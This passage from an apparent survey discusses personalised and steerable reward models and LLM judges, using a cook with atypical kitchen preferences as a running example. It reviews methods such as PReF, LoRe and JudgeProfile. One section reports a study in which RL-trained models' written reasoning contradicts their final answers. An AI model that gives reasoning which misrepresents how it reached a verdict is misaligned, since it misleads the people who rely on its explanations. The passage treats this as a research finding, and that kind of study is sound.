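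Training the summariser on how useful its summaries are can reduce such losses. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for job recommendations, rewarding a small model for short profiles that predict how a person will respond to jobs the model hasn't seen. A single user can get a similar effect without training by having a model draft several profiles, testing each on choices the model didn't read, and keeping the one that gets the most default-opposed pairs right. If every draft leaves out the order of the four items, she can copy it from her rubric.

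## Judges built to be steered between values

A rubric or profile serves one user, so each new user needs a new one. A developer could instead build a single judge with settings that each user can adjust. The cook would raise "items within reach" and accept a lower setting for "bare surfaces", while her neighbour, who knocks things over, would do the opposite.

A judge that can be steered between values is an example of steerable pluralism, one of three kinds of pluralism that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. The model can be steered towards a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its response has to reflect that choice faithfully. In Overton pluralism a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and in distributional pluralism it gives each answer as often as some population does.

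Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the main positions, such as expanding them broadly, adding exemptions or keeping current access. A distributional model gives each position in proportion to the share of residents who hold it. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility answers from that priority. Only a steerable model suits a user who wants a reward for her own robot, because neither a list of positions nor a survey of opinions would score an episode for her.

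Sorensen and colleagues also propose a way to test steerability. A trade-off function f combines several objectives into one score, for example by weighting them. The tester steers the model M towards each function in turn and adds up the results:

total = Σ f(M steered to f)

A model that sticks to its default scores well only on trade-offs that resemble that default. In 2024 they knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. *Steerable Pluralism*, described next, adapted two datasets for the purpose, and the *EVALUESTEER* benchmark (2025) measures how well reward models can be steered towards values and preferences.

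### Scoring attributes and measuring the distance

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed a method called few-shot comparative regression. It works in four steps:

1. The designers choose a list of attributes and define each one, including what a high and a low score mean.
2. For each attribute, software picks five labelled cases that resemble the new one. Together they have to show every possible score on that attribute.
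3. The judge reads the definition, the labelled cases and all the new responses side by side. For each response it writes a sentence of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100.
4. Software rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and picks the response closest to the user's target, which is a list of the levels she wants.

The distance is

distance = √ Σ (sₖ − tₖ)²

where sₖ is the response's score on attribute k and tₖ is the target level.

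Suppose the two attributes are "bare surfaces" and "items within reach". The neighbour sets his target at 1.0 and 0.3, and the cook sets hers at 0.6 and 1.0:

| Kitchen | Bare surfaces | Within reach | Distance for the neighbour | Distance for the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cupboards | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Four items on the counter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The two users get opposite verdicts from the same four scores. The judge never receives the target, so its default can't affect the final comparison, and software can reuse the stored scores for any number of users. Adams and colleagues used the distance only to select responses, but its negative could serve as a reward for training an agent.

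A target of 0.5 for detail penalises too much detail as well as too little, whereas a positive weight always favours the more detailed answer. But the formula treats every attribute as equally important. The penalty for missing the cook's target for bare surfaces by 0.4 is the same as for missing her target for reach by 0.4, although she cares far more about reach. Adams and colleagues leave weighted targets to future work.

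### Two benchmarks without real users

The first benchmark adapts the Moral Integrity Corpus, which contains questions from the forum AskReddit and chatbots' replies. Three annotators linked each reply to rules of thumb and marked whether the reply agreed with those rules. They also marked which of six moral values were involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Adding up their marks gives seven levels per value. The second benchmark uses HelpSteer2, in which people rated pairs of chatbot replies on five levels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first test set has 336 questions and the second has 500.

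Adams and colleagues tested every possible combination of levels as a target, 117,649 for the moral values and 3,125 for HelpSteer2, along with random samples of 60 and 50 targets. None of the targets come from real users. A choice counts as correct if the chosen reply has the labelled scores closest to the target.

An ordinary reward model and a language model without a target both scored about as well as random choice on average. This is expected, because they make the same choice whatever the target is, while the targets favor widely different choices. The default therefore gives almost no advantage here, as in the test with random tastes that Spohn and colleagues designed.

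The main comparison is with a judge that receives the target in words, such as "strongly demonstrates care", and picks a reply directly. The table gives accuracy on the sampled targets, averaging over or voting among five runs:

| Benchmark | Model | Target in the prompt | Scores and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral values | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
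| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Kaleido, a model trained to assess whether a value supports or opposes an action, did only slightly better than chance.

The distance method won every comparison, but most of its scores were low. If about half the choices are default-opposed, even an overall score of 68.4 per cent could mean accuracy as low as 37 per cent on those. Including the labelled cases raised the method's accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.9 points, and showing the directly prompted judge examples of correct choices didn't reliably help. Most of the method's advantage seems to come from separating the scores from the choice.

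The method is also slow. With the 3-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, a single run took 131 seconds per moral question, compared with 8 seconds for the directly prompted judge and 0.1 seconds for the reward model. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours. Part of the delay came from software that enforced the output format, and the rest came from using longer prompts and a separate prompt for each attribute.

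### Low targets and mixed ones

Adams and colleagues also tested two extreme targets, one with every attribute set to 1 and one with every attribute set to 0. On HelpSteer2, the low target describes a reply that is unhelpful, wrong, incoherent, simple and short. Few people would want such a reply, but the target is a severe test of whether a judge can move away from its default.

The model without a target matched the high target more often than the low one. So did the reward model, especially on HelpSteer2. The directly prompted judge had difficulty matching the low target even though the prompt described it, while the distance method was about equally accurate on both targets.

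This balance comes partly from the arithmetic. If one reply scores higher than the other on every attribute, the software picks it under the high target and the other under the low target, so a wrong score is equally harmful in both cases. This helps an atypical user, but it depends on the scores being free of the judge's default preferences. A judge that favours bare counters might also underrate the cook's kitchen on "within reach", and changing the target wouldn't correct that score.

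Mixed targets are closer to what the cook needs, since she wants one attribute high and accepts less of another. Both methods became less accurate as targets included more attributes. With all five HelpSteer2 attributes, the directly prompted judge's accuracy fell to chance, while the distance method's stayed above chance.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found a related problem in steering the text a model writes. When five values were steered at once, at strengths from +2 to −2, the value set to +2 dominated the output, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. If judges respond to prompts in the same way, a user who wants the opposite of a judge's default may get only a weaker version of that default.

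### Training a model to adopt a perspective

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) trained small models on two datasets to answer from whatever perspective the prompt names. Value Kaleidoscope pairs 31,000 scenarios, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with values such as the right to life. The model has to decide whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model has to predict a demographic group's most common answer to a survey question. The training sets contained 174,000 and 77,000 examples respectively.

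They compared five methods:

- Prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, with no training.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answers alone.
- Human-written reasoning adds the justifications that come with Value Kaleidoscope.
- Synthetic reasoning replaces these with text from GPT-4.1 Mini. When that model got an answer wrong, it received the right one and wrote a justification for it.
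- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own reasoning and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is GRPO, as in the training of RewardAnything, with 16 attempts at each case.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 62.4% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 55.7% |
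| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.1% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Human-written reasoning | 78.7% | 79.4% | – | – |
| Synthetic reasoning | 76.9% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 81.3% | 72.3% | 70.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that synthetic reasoning did worse than no reasoning because it was too long. Training gives every token (a word or part of a word) equal weight, so an answer that follows 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning contributes little to training. The human justifications were only 20 to 40 tokens long.

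Reinforcement learning also needed less data. With Llama, it needed only 10 to 20 per cent of the Value Kaleidoscope examples and 25 to 30 per cent of the OpinionQA examples to match the other training methods. That is still at least 17,000 labelled examples.

GPT-4.1, which received only a prompt, scored 76.5 per cent on Value Kaleidoscope and 66.3 on OpinionQA, so the best small models beat it by 5 and 6 points. But when the three possible answers on Value Kaleidoscope counted equally, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher, with 72.3 per cent against 71.9 for the better of the two small models. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 was right on about 54 per cent of the cases where the value neither supports nor opposes the action, compared with 37 per cent for each of the small models. A steered judge needs to recognise such cases, for example that "Keep things within reach" has no bearing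 on whether the floor is clean.

These results don't show how the models handle default-opposed cases, because Zhang and colleagues report no run without the perspective. Most groups probably favour the same answer on many survey questions, so a model could get those questions right while ignoring the group.

### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

A judge that explains its verdicts would help the cook find out why it rejected a kitchen, provided the explanation matches the verdict. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the question and the written reasoning but not the perspective, and asked it to choose the answer the reasoning supported. It chose the model's actual answer this often:

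| Model | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompting | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompting | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, human-written reasoning | 82.2% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, synthetic reasoning | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 70.3% |

So the most accurate Llama model on both datasets was among the least consistent. Zhang and colleagues read 20 of its mismatched explanations, all of which weighed several points of view. They conclude that reinforcement learning encourages pluralistic reasoning, which makes the final position harder to identify.

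A simpler explanation is that the reward depended only on the answer, so training did nothing to keep the reasoning consistent with it. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation better. When the model was asked whether autonomy supports diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, its reasoning was that autonomy supports it "with some reservations", but its answer was that autonomy opposes it. The answer matches the label, but the reasoning would mislead anyone who relied on it. Even if the reasoning always agreed with the answer, that wouldn't prove that the reasoning had produced the answer.

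### Changing the weights of 87 attributes

A more recent approach leaves the judge's parameters unchanged and learns how much weight to give each attribute. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. After two judges with a strong bias towards one response position were excluded, judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. A judge's default preferences may therefore depend largely on how it weighs the attributes, and a judge that ranks responses wrongly for a user might still describe them correctly. However, agreement was weaker on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64 per cent).

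The reweighted verdict uses a formula much like Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid( b + Σ wₖdₖ )

Here dₖ records which response has more of attribute k, wₖ is the learned weight and b is a constant. A weight can be negative, so the method can reverse a default as well as weaken it. Preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of the 17 data sources and less wordy in another.

Learning separate weights for each source raised average accuracy from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, so it corrected at least 16 per cent of the wrong verdicts. With 256 labels per source, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.1 points for the four judges tested, but with 32 labels, two of the four got slightly worse. The cook's 100 labels would fall between these amounts.

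Comparing each pair on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights reduced this to 12 calls and kept 70 to 87 per cent of the gain, although choosing those six required the full training set. When Cao and colleagues gave the judges the same six attributes as a rubric, the most accurate judge did as well as with learned weights, and the other three did 2 to 3 points worse.

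### Values missing from the design

None of these three studies fully tests a steered judge on a value for which it has no labelled data. Zhang and colleagues kept the test scenarios out of training but report no results for held-out values, and they acknowledge that their method needs labelled data from the same domain. Cao and colleagues tested each set of weights on the source that supplied its labels. The version of the distance method without labelled cases comes closest, scoring between 53 and 56 per cent. Yu and colleagues did hold out 50 criteria when testing RewardAnything, which takes criteria as free text. Wu and Bodhwani recommend holding out whole groups and combinations of attributes, because a model may handle two settings separately but fail when a user combines them.

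The choice of attributes also limits what a user can ask for. Neither "bare surfaces" nor "within reach" measures the order of the four items. If the salt and oil swap places, both scores stay the same, and so does the kitchen's distance from every possible target. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in their roadmap that the choice of attributes can be arbitrary, and that designers may want to exclude some, such as hate speech. Unusual users are the most likely to need an attribute that nobody thought to include.

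In return, the user supplies much less. With Zhang and colleagues' models, she only names a value or group, because the builder has already collected tens of thousands of labels. With the distance method, she provides five or six numbers, and the examples come from 296 or 500 labelled questions. The numbers may be hard to choose, since the cook has no obvious way to know whether she wants bare surfaces at 0.6 or 0.4. Reweighting moves some of the work back to her, because someone has to label pairs for each new set of priorities.

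The distance method also lets the cook add an attribute without retraining the judge. She could define "the four items stand in order from left to right" and set its target to 1. She would then be writing a rubric again, but giving each line a target level instead of a weight.

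## Training a reward model on the user's own labels

Some of a cook's habits, such as how far she keeps the kettle from the edge of the counter, are hard to put into a rubric, but she can still tell which of two kitchens suits her better. Software can use her choices as labels to train a reward model. This changes the judge's parameters and requires only labels from her, so the main question is how many she has to give.

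### A separate model for each user

The obvious approach is to train a reward model only on the user's preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The preferences of the nine in ten labellers who want everything in the cupboards then don't affect the model.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, consider training a separate reward model for each user infeasible in most cases. A reward model typically needs thousands of labelled pairs, and someone has to train and store each model. In their tests, separate models needed about 25 times as many answers from each user as the shared model described below to reach the same performance. By that ratio, if the shared model needed 20 answers from the cook, a separate model would need about 500. At just under a minute per label, as in the study by He and colleagues, the cook would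 spend about 20 minutes labelling for the shared model and a full working day for the separate one.

### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, divide the reward model into two parts. All users share a large network that converts an outcome into a short list of numbers, called reward features. Each user also has a personal list of weights, one per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

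r(outcome) = Σ wₖφₖ(outcome)

Here φₖ is feature k and wₖ is how much this user likes it, with a negative weight for something she dislikes. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( Σ wₖ[φₖ(A) − φₖ(B)] )

Suppose two features happen to match "bare surfaces" and "within reach". As before, the kitchen with everything in the cupboards scores 0.9 and 0.2, and the one with four items on the counter scores 0.5 and 0.9. For an average user with weights of 3.7 and 0.4, the cupboard kitchen's total score is 1.2 higher, which means a 77 per cent chance of choosing it. If the cook's weights are 1 and 3, its total is 1.7 lower and the chance falls to 15 per cent. Real learned features have no names and may not correspond to anything a person would put into words.

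Training has two stages. In the first, many people label pairs, and each label is tagged with an anonymous rater number. The software adjusts the shared features and all the raters' weights together. In the second, when a new user arrives, the software freezes the features and fits only her weights. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights under which her answers are most probable. This method is reliable with few labels because there are no false optima where the software could get stuck.

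The raters' numbers are essential. When Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without them, and refitted its last layer to each new user, it predicted people's choices no better than before. Opposite tastes largely cancel out when labels are pooled, so training does little to make the model represent the things people disagree about.

#### Tests with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users differed. They defined 13 measurable properties of a chatbot's response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the question. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 possible users. The training set had about 61,000 pairs of responses, and the test used 500 users who had labelled none of these pairs.

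With 10 labelled pairs from each new user, the shared-feature model predicted about 70 per cent of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same pairs as few-shot examples, did no better than chance. The shared-feature model adapted well with 30 pairs, and further labels helped only slightly, so Barreto and colleagues say a few dozen pairs are enough to personalise it. They also used it for best-of-N selection with up to 40 candidates. The simulated users preferred its picks to those of an ordinary reward model, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

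The comparison with prompted judges favors the reward model, though, because its shared features were learned from raters with preferences about the same 13 properties. Each test user was a new combination of those preferences. Gemini and GPT-4o had no such training and little indication that properties such as the number of adverbs mattered. A few dozen labels might be far too few for a user who cares about something that none of the training raters cared about.

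In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models in place of users. They kept only pairs on which at least three of these reward models disagreed with the majority. Their own model learned features from all but one of the reward models, then adapted to the remaining one using 50 labels. In most cases, it matched or beat the versions without user-specific features.

#### More raters or more labels

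Their mathematical analysis also addresses how to collect the training labels. Suppose m raters each label n pairs. For any one model, the gap between its average loss on those labels and its average loss for the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

√( 2g(W/n + B) / m )

when m is large. W measures how much the loss varies among one user's labels, B measures how much the average loss varies between users, and g depends on how certain the statement has to be. More labels per rater reduce only W/n, while more raters reduce everything. If W and B are equal, collecting 1,000 labels from 100 people gives a bound more than twice as high as collecting one label each from 1,000 people. A larger group should also help the cook directly, because it is more likely to include someone who wants what she wants.

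### LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use nearly the same formula, with shared rewards Rₖ in place of the features and a restriction on the weights:

r(outcome) = Σ wₖRₖ(outcome), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σ wₖ = 1

A user's reward is therefore a weighted average of the shared rewards. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same raters. The table gives the accuracy for new users, and its last column treats the ordinary model as the default:

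| Dataset | New users | Labels per new user | Ordinary model | LoRe | Minimum on default-opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1,000 (simulated) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 51% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 26% |

The PersonalLLM result is the strongest, but the test suits the method unusually well. Each simulated user is a random mixture of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that add up to one, as LoRe assumes. Each pair contains the user's highest-rated and lowest-rated of eight responses, so close calls are rare.

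On the Reddit summaries, where real people chose between two summaries of a post, LoRe's lead over the ordinary model shrank when the training raters had labelled more. With 100 labels from each rater, LoRe led by 6.2 points, 66.2 per cent to 60.0. With 150, as in the table, it led by 2.4 points.

LoRe's reported gain of 10 points from about four labels on PRISM is remarkably large, but another test did not reproduce it. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe on PRISM with a similar split of the users. It scored 63.1 per cent for new users, slightly below the 64.2 per cent of their ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They were testing a rival method and had less reason to get the best results from LoRe, but an 8-point difference between two tests of the same method still makes the original gain hard to rely on.

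### Choosing the next question

The method that Shenfeld and colleagues developed is called PReF. It also adds up shared rewards, but its weights can be negative and needn't add up to one. To fit a new user, the software minimises

penalty = −Σ log sigmoid( Σ wₖdₖ ) + (β/2) Σ wₖ²

The first sum runs over her answers, and dₖ is the difference in shared reward k between the outcome she chose and the one she rejected. The last term, an L2 penalty with strength β, keeps the weights small so that a handful of answers can't produce extreme ones.

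PReF also decides which pair to ask about next. It looks for the pair whose predicted score difference could change most, given what her answers have left uncertain about her weights. In general this requires some matrix algebra, but the idea is simple if each pair differs on only one shared reward:

uncertainty = |d| / √precision, where precision = β + Σ p(1 − p)d²

This sum runs over the answered pairs that differ on the same shared reward, and p is the predicted probability of her choice. An answer adds the most when p is 0.5, meaning the model considered both choices equally likely. If the two outcomes differ by 1 on that reward, such an answer adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

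Suppose β is 2 and the cook has answered eight questions about cleanliness, each adding 0.25 to the precision. The precision for cleanliness is then 4, and the uncertainty about another such pair is 0.50. She has answered nothing about bare surfaces, so the precision there is still 2 and the uncertainty is 0.71. Because that uncertainty is higher, the next question will be about bare surfaces. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by this method did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

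Unlike the dialogue that Blair and colleagues designed, this rule can also expose a wrong default that is predicted with high confidence. PReF measures uncertainty about the cook's weights rather than about the verdict, so it can select a question about the empty counter even when confidence in the predicted verdict is high. It can't select questions about differences that the shared rewards don't capture.

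#### Results with simulated and real users

PReF learns its shared rewards from many people's judgments of the same pairs. Few datasets have such overlapping labels, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used language models to simulate users. One dataset had seven attributes, such as length, and each of its 84 users had two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. With fewer than 10 answers from a new user, PReF ranked responses 10 to 15 per cent better than a single model for everyone. On PRISM, using more than six shared rewards helped little when each user gave 40 answers.

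A further test of PReF used 28 volunteers and the shared rewards learned from the 84 simulated users. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices were used to fit that volunteer's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was that answer revised to suit the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the revised answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent).

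This is better evidence than simulated users can give, but a revised answer might please people in general, not just the volunteer it was revised for. Revising some answers with another volunteer's weights would have shown how much of the preference was personal. The trial also measured the quality of the generated answers, not how accurately the reward model judged pairs.

Another test compared labels with instructions that PRISM's participants had written to tell a chatbot how to behave for them. Answers generated with these instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9 per cent of the time. PReF's answers beat them 76.7 per cent of the time after 5 labels and 80.2 per cent after 10. However, a language model picked the winners, and language models had also produced many of the labels behind PReF's shared rewards. PReF may therefore have partly learned what such simulated users like.

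### Learning from how other users adapt

GPO, VPL and PAL are older methods that learn from a group and adapt to an individual. GPO trains a network that takes a user's earlier labelled pairs as input and predicts her next choice. VPL's encoder compresses her labelled pairs into a list of numbers, which the reward model receives along with each outcome. PAL represents her as an ideal point that mixes those of a few typical users, and scores an outcome by its distance from that point. On Personalized RewardBench, all three scored below the best general-purpose judges.

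Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL and PAL with PReF on simulated users. The table shows how often each method's personalised answers beat the original ones, according to its caption, although the accompanying text describes the figures as a measure of how well each method predicts choices:

| Method | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
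| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

With five labels, VPL did as well as PReF, but it stopped improving after ten. Bose and colleagues likewise found that extra labels made little difference to the results of VPL and PAL, apparently because the numbers representing each user hardly changed.

Meta Reward Modeling, the method that Cai and colleagues proposed in January 2026, uses weighted shared rewards but concentrates on where the fitting starts. Every user begins with the same weights, w₀. The software then takes one small step towards the weights that fit her labels:

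w = w₀ − α × (slope of the penalty on her labels)

The constant α sets the size of the step. During training, the software takes this step using a few of each rater's labels and checks how well the adjusted weights predict that rater's other labels. It then revises w₀ and the shared rewards so that adjusting the weights with a few labels gives better predictions.

The training also gives more influence to raters whose choices remain hard to predict after the adjustment. It multiplies each rater's loss L by sigmoid((L − τ) / γ), where τ is the median loss and γ is 0.5. If the median is 0.7, a rater with a loss of 1.7 gets a multiplier of 0.88, while one with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27. This should help people with unusual tastes, but careless raters also have high losses, so they gain influence too.

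Cai and colleagues tested the method on new users of PRISM, with about six conversations per person divided between fitting and testing, and on the Reddit summaries with 50 labels per new user:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same base as the others | 64.9% | 69.0% |
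| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Meta Reward Modeling scored highest on both, but it beat the ordinary model built on the same base by only 0.7 and 1.2 points. Gains this small mean it got only 2 to 4 per cent of the default-opposed pairs right. On PRISM, none of the four other methods in the table beat a model that has no information about the user.

Every method improved steadily as Cai and colleagues added labels from each new user. Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate at every number of labels, including the smallest. LoRe improved noticeably only when users supplied more labels, perhaps because it has to find their weights without a good starting point. The improvement across all methods conflicts with Bose and colleagues' finding that VPL and PAL barely respond to extra labels, so it is unclear which method makes the best use of them.

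Results are less encouraging for the tenth of new PRISM users whose preferences were predicted least accurately. Meta Reward Modeling was right 37.9 per cent of the time for these users, compared with 36.1 per cent for a version without the learned starting point. Some of them are probably in the bottom tenth by chance, since each had only a few test conversations. But others may consistently prefer the responses that the model ranks lower, in which case its verdicts would be more useful if they were reversed.

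### Preferences that no weighting can express

LoRe's restriction on the weights can stop a user from ever getting her way. For any two outcomes, the difference between her scores is

r(A) − r(B) = Σ wₖ[Rₖ(A) − Rₖ(B)]

If every shared reward scores A above B, all the terms in brackets are positive. No weight can be negative and at least one must be above zero, so the total is positive too. The user's fitted reward will therefore score A above B whatever labels they give.

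Suppose LoRe has learned two shared rewards, and the cupboards score 1.2 points higher than the counter on one and 0.1 higher on the other. The difference between their scores for the cook must then lie between 0.1 and 1.2. Even if she labels a thousand pairs, the model will predict at least a 52 per cent chance that she prefers the cupboards.

This happens only if none of the shared rewards favours what she prefers. If enough training raters wanted their kettles on the counter, training could produce a reward that favours it. The restriction therefore matters most for people whose tastes were rare among the raters. Bose and colleagues' simulated users could not expose the problem, because each was a weighted average of the same ten reward models. None of them could prefer an outcome that all ten models ranked lower.

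The formulas of PReF and Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, which can reverse a shared preference, but the reversal applies to everything the feature covers. A negative weight on "bare surfaces" would favour both the kettle on the counter and the dirty pans beside it. To tell them apart, the model needs a feature that scores them differently. If it has no feature for the order of the items, swapping the salt and the oil leaves every score unchanged, and the model will give each arrangement a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, whatever the user's weights are.

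If the fitted model still gets most of the cook's answers about the counter wrong, it probably lacks a suitable feature. Barreto and colleagues mention that developers could add handmade features to their model. Hers could be a software check that returns 1 when the four items stand in order and 0 otherwise. Her labels would then determine the check's weight, whereas she had to choose it herself when she wrote her rubric.

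### The pull towards the population

Even when a suitable weight exists, a few labels may not be enough to learn it. Many methods start from a typical value and move away from it only as evidence accumulates. This approach, called shrinkage, reduces the average error over all users because a few surprising answers from one person are often noise.

A simple model shows what shrinkage does to an atypical user. Suppose the average weight on "bare surfaces" is +1 and the cook's true weight is −1. The model treats the population average as evidence with a precision of 2, and each relevant label adds a precision of 0.25, the maximum from the earlier formula. If weights and errors follow a normal distribution, the expected estimate after n labels is

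( 2 × (+1) + 0.25n × (−1) ) / ( 2 + 0.25n )

The table compares this with shrinkage of the same strength towards zero, which is what PReF's L2 penalty does:

| Relevant labels | Shrinkage towards the average | Shrinkage towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 40 | −0.67 | −0.83 |

After 4 labels, a model that shrinks towards the average still predicts that the cook likes bare surfaces. After 8, its estimate of her preference is zero on average, so it would still have the wrong sign in about half of such cases. These counts include only labels that concern bare surfaces. If a quarter of randomly chosen pairs do, she would need to label about 32 pairs to get 8 such labels, so she would benefit especially from well-chosen questions.

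Shrinkage towards zero gets the sign right sooner, but its estimates are less accurate for typical users. If a user's true weight is +1, the estimate starts at zero and is expected to reach only +0.33 after 4 labels, whereas shrinkage towards the average would have been right from the start. With a precision of 2, users' weights have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the cook is almost three standard deviations from the average. A developer who wants good average accuracy has little reason to choose the method that suits the cook.

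Meta Reward Modeling also pulls users towards the population, because every user starts from the same weights, w₀, and takes one step. In the PRISM test, the step size α was only 0.001, which would leave an unusual user's weights close to everyone else's unless the shared rewards differ greatly between outcomes.

### Values inherited from the base model

Both shared features and separate models usually start from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues studied what reward models inherit from it by having ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the greatest thing ever, in various wordings, and half for the worst. The answers came from word lists that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns individual achievement ("success", "freedom"),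 and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference was medium by the usual statistical standards. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

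The underlying language models already differed in the same way before they were trained as reward models. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of a Llama and a Gemma model, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger models is unlikely to solve the problem.

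To find out whether preference data can remove the bias, they trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. When they trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second source, the gap shrank with more data. They estimate that mitigating it requires about 100,000 pairs or more.

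Even that may not be enough for other models. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from the other two families' models after training on 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this may preserve its biases too.

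#### What this means for a few dozen labels

These results don't show that the cook needs 100,000 labels. The pairs in the experiments came from general collections and weren't selected to correct a preference for freedom or love, so most of them probably contained little evidence about it. A label on a default-opposed pair addresses the disagreement directly, and the Bradley-Terry penalty gives it extra influence.

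But the results make it unsafe to assume that a few dozen labels will replace the base model's values. With shared features, her labels change only the weights, so the features keep whatever they inherited. Her weights can compensate for the inherited preferences on the kinds of pair she has labelled, but those preferences may still determine the verdict on a case she never considered, such as where to put a new toaster. If she trains a separate model, her labels can in principle change all of it. Christian and colleagues never trained on one person's labels, so their experiments can't show how much a few hundred would change it. They also tested one-word answers to abstract questions, which may be a poor guide to verdicts on kitchens.

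The choice of base model influences the default, and changing it requires no extra labels from the user. The cook could have the software train two reward models on the same answers, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, then test both on default-opposed pairs that she held back. With 10 pairs, if one model got 7 right and the other 6, the result would be too close to favor either, but 9 against 3 would be a good reason to switch to the better one.

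## What training does with the judge's remaining errors

A reward model that gets 9 of the cook's 10 held-out pairs right may still slightly favour bare counters. In a single comparison, this bias matters only if it outweighs her preference. But an agent in training produces thousands of outcomes, and the algorithm disproportionately reinforces those whose scores the bias has raised.

### The best of sixteen plans

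Suppose the robot uses best-of-N with 16 plans, and the judge scores each plan as follows:

score = u + k·d

Here u is how good a plan is for the cook, d is how good it is by the judge's default, and k is how strongly the judge is still pulled toward that default. Among the robot's plans, u and d each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is c, which is positive if plans that are good by the default are usually good for her too.

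The gain for the cook follows in three steps:

1. The score has a variance of 1 + k² + 2kc, and its covariance with u is 1 + kc.
2. Among plans with a given score s, the average of u is therefore s(1 + kc) / (1 + k² + 2kc).
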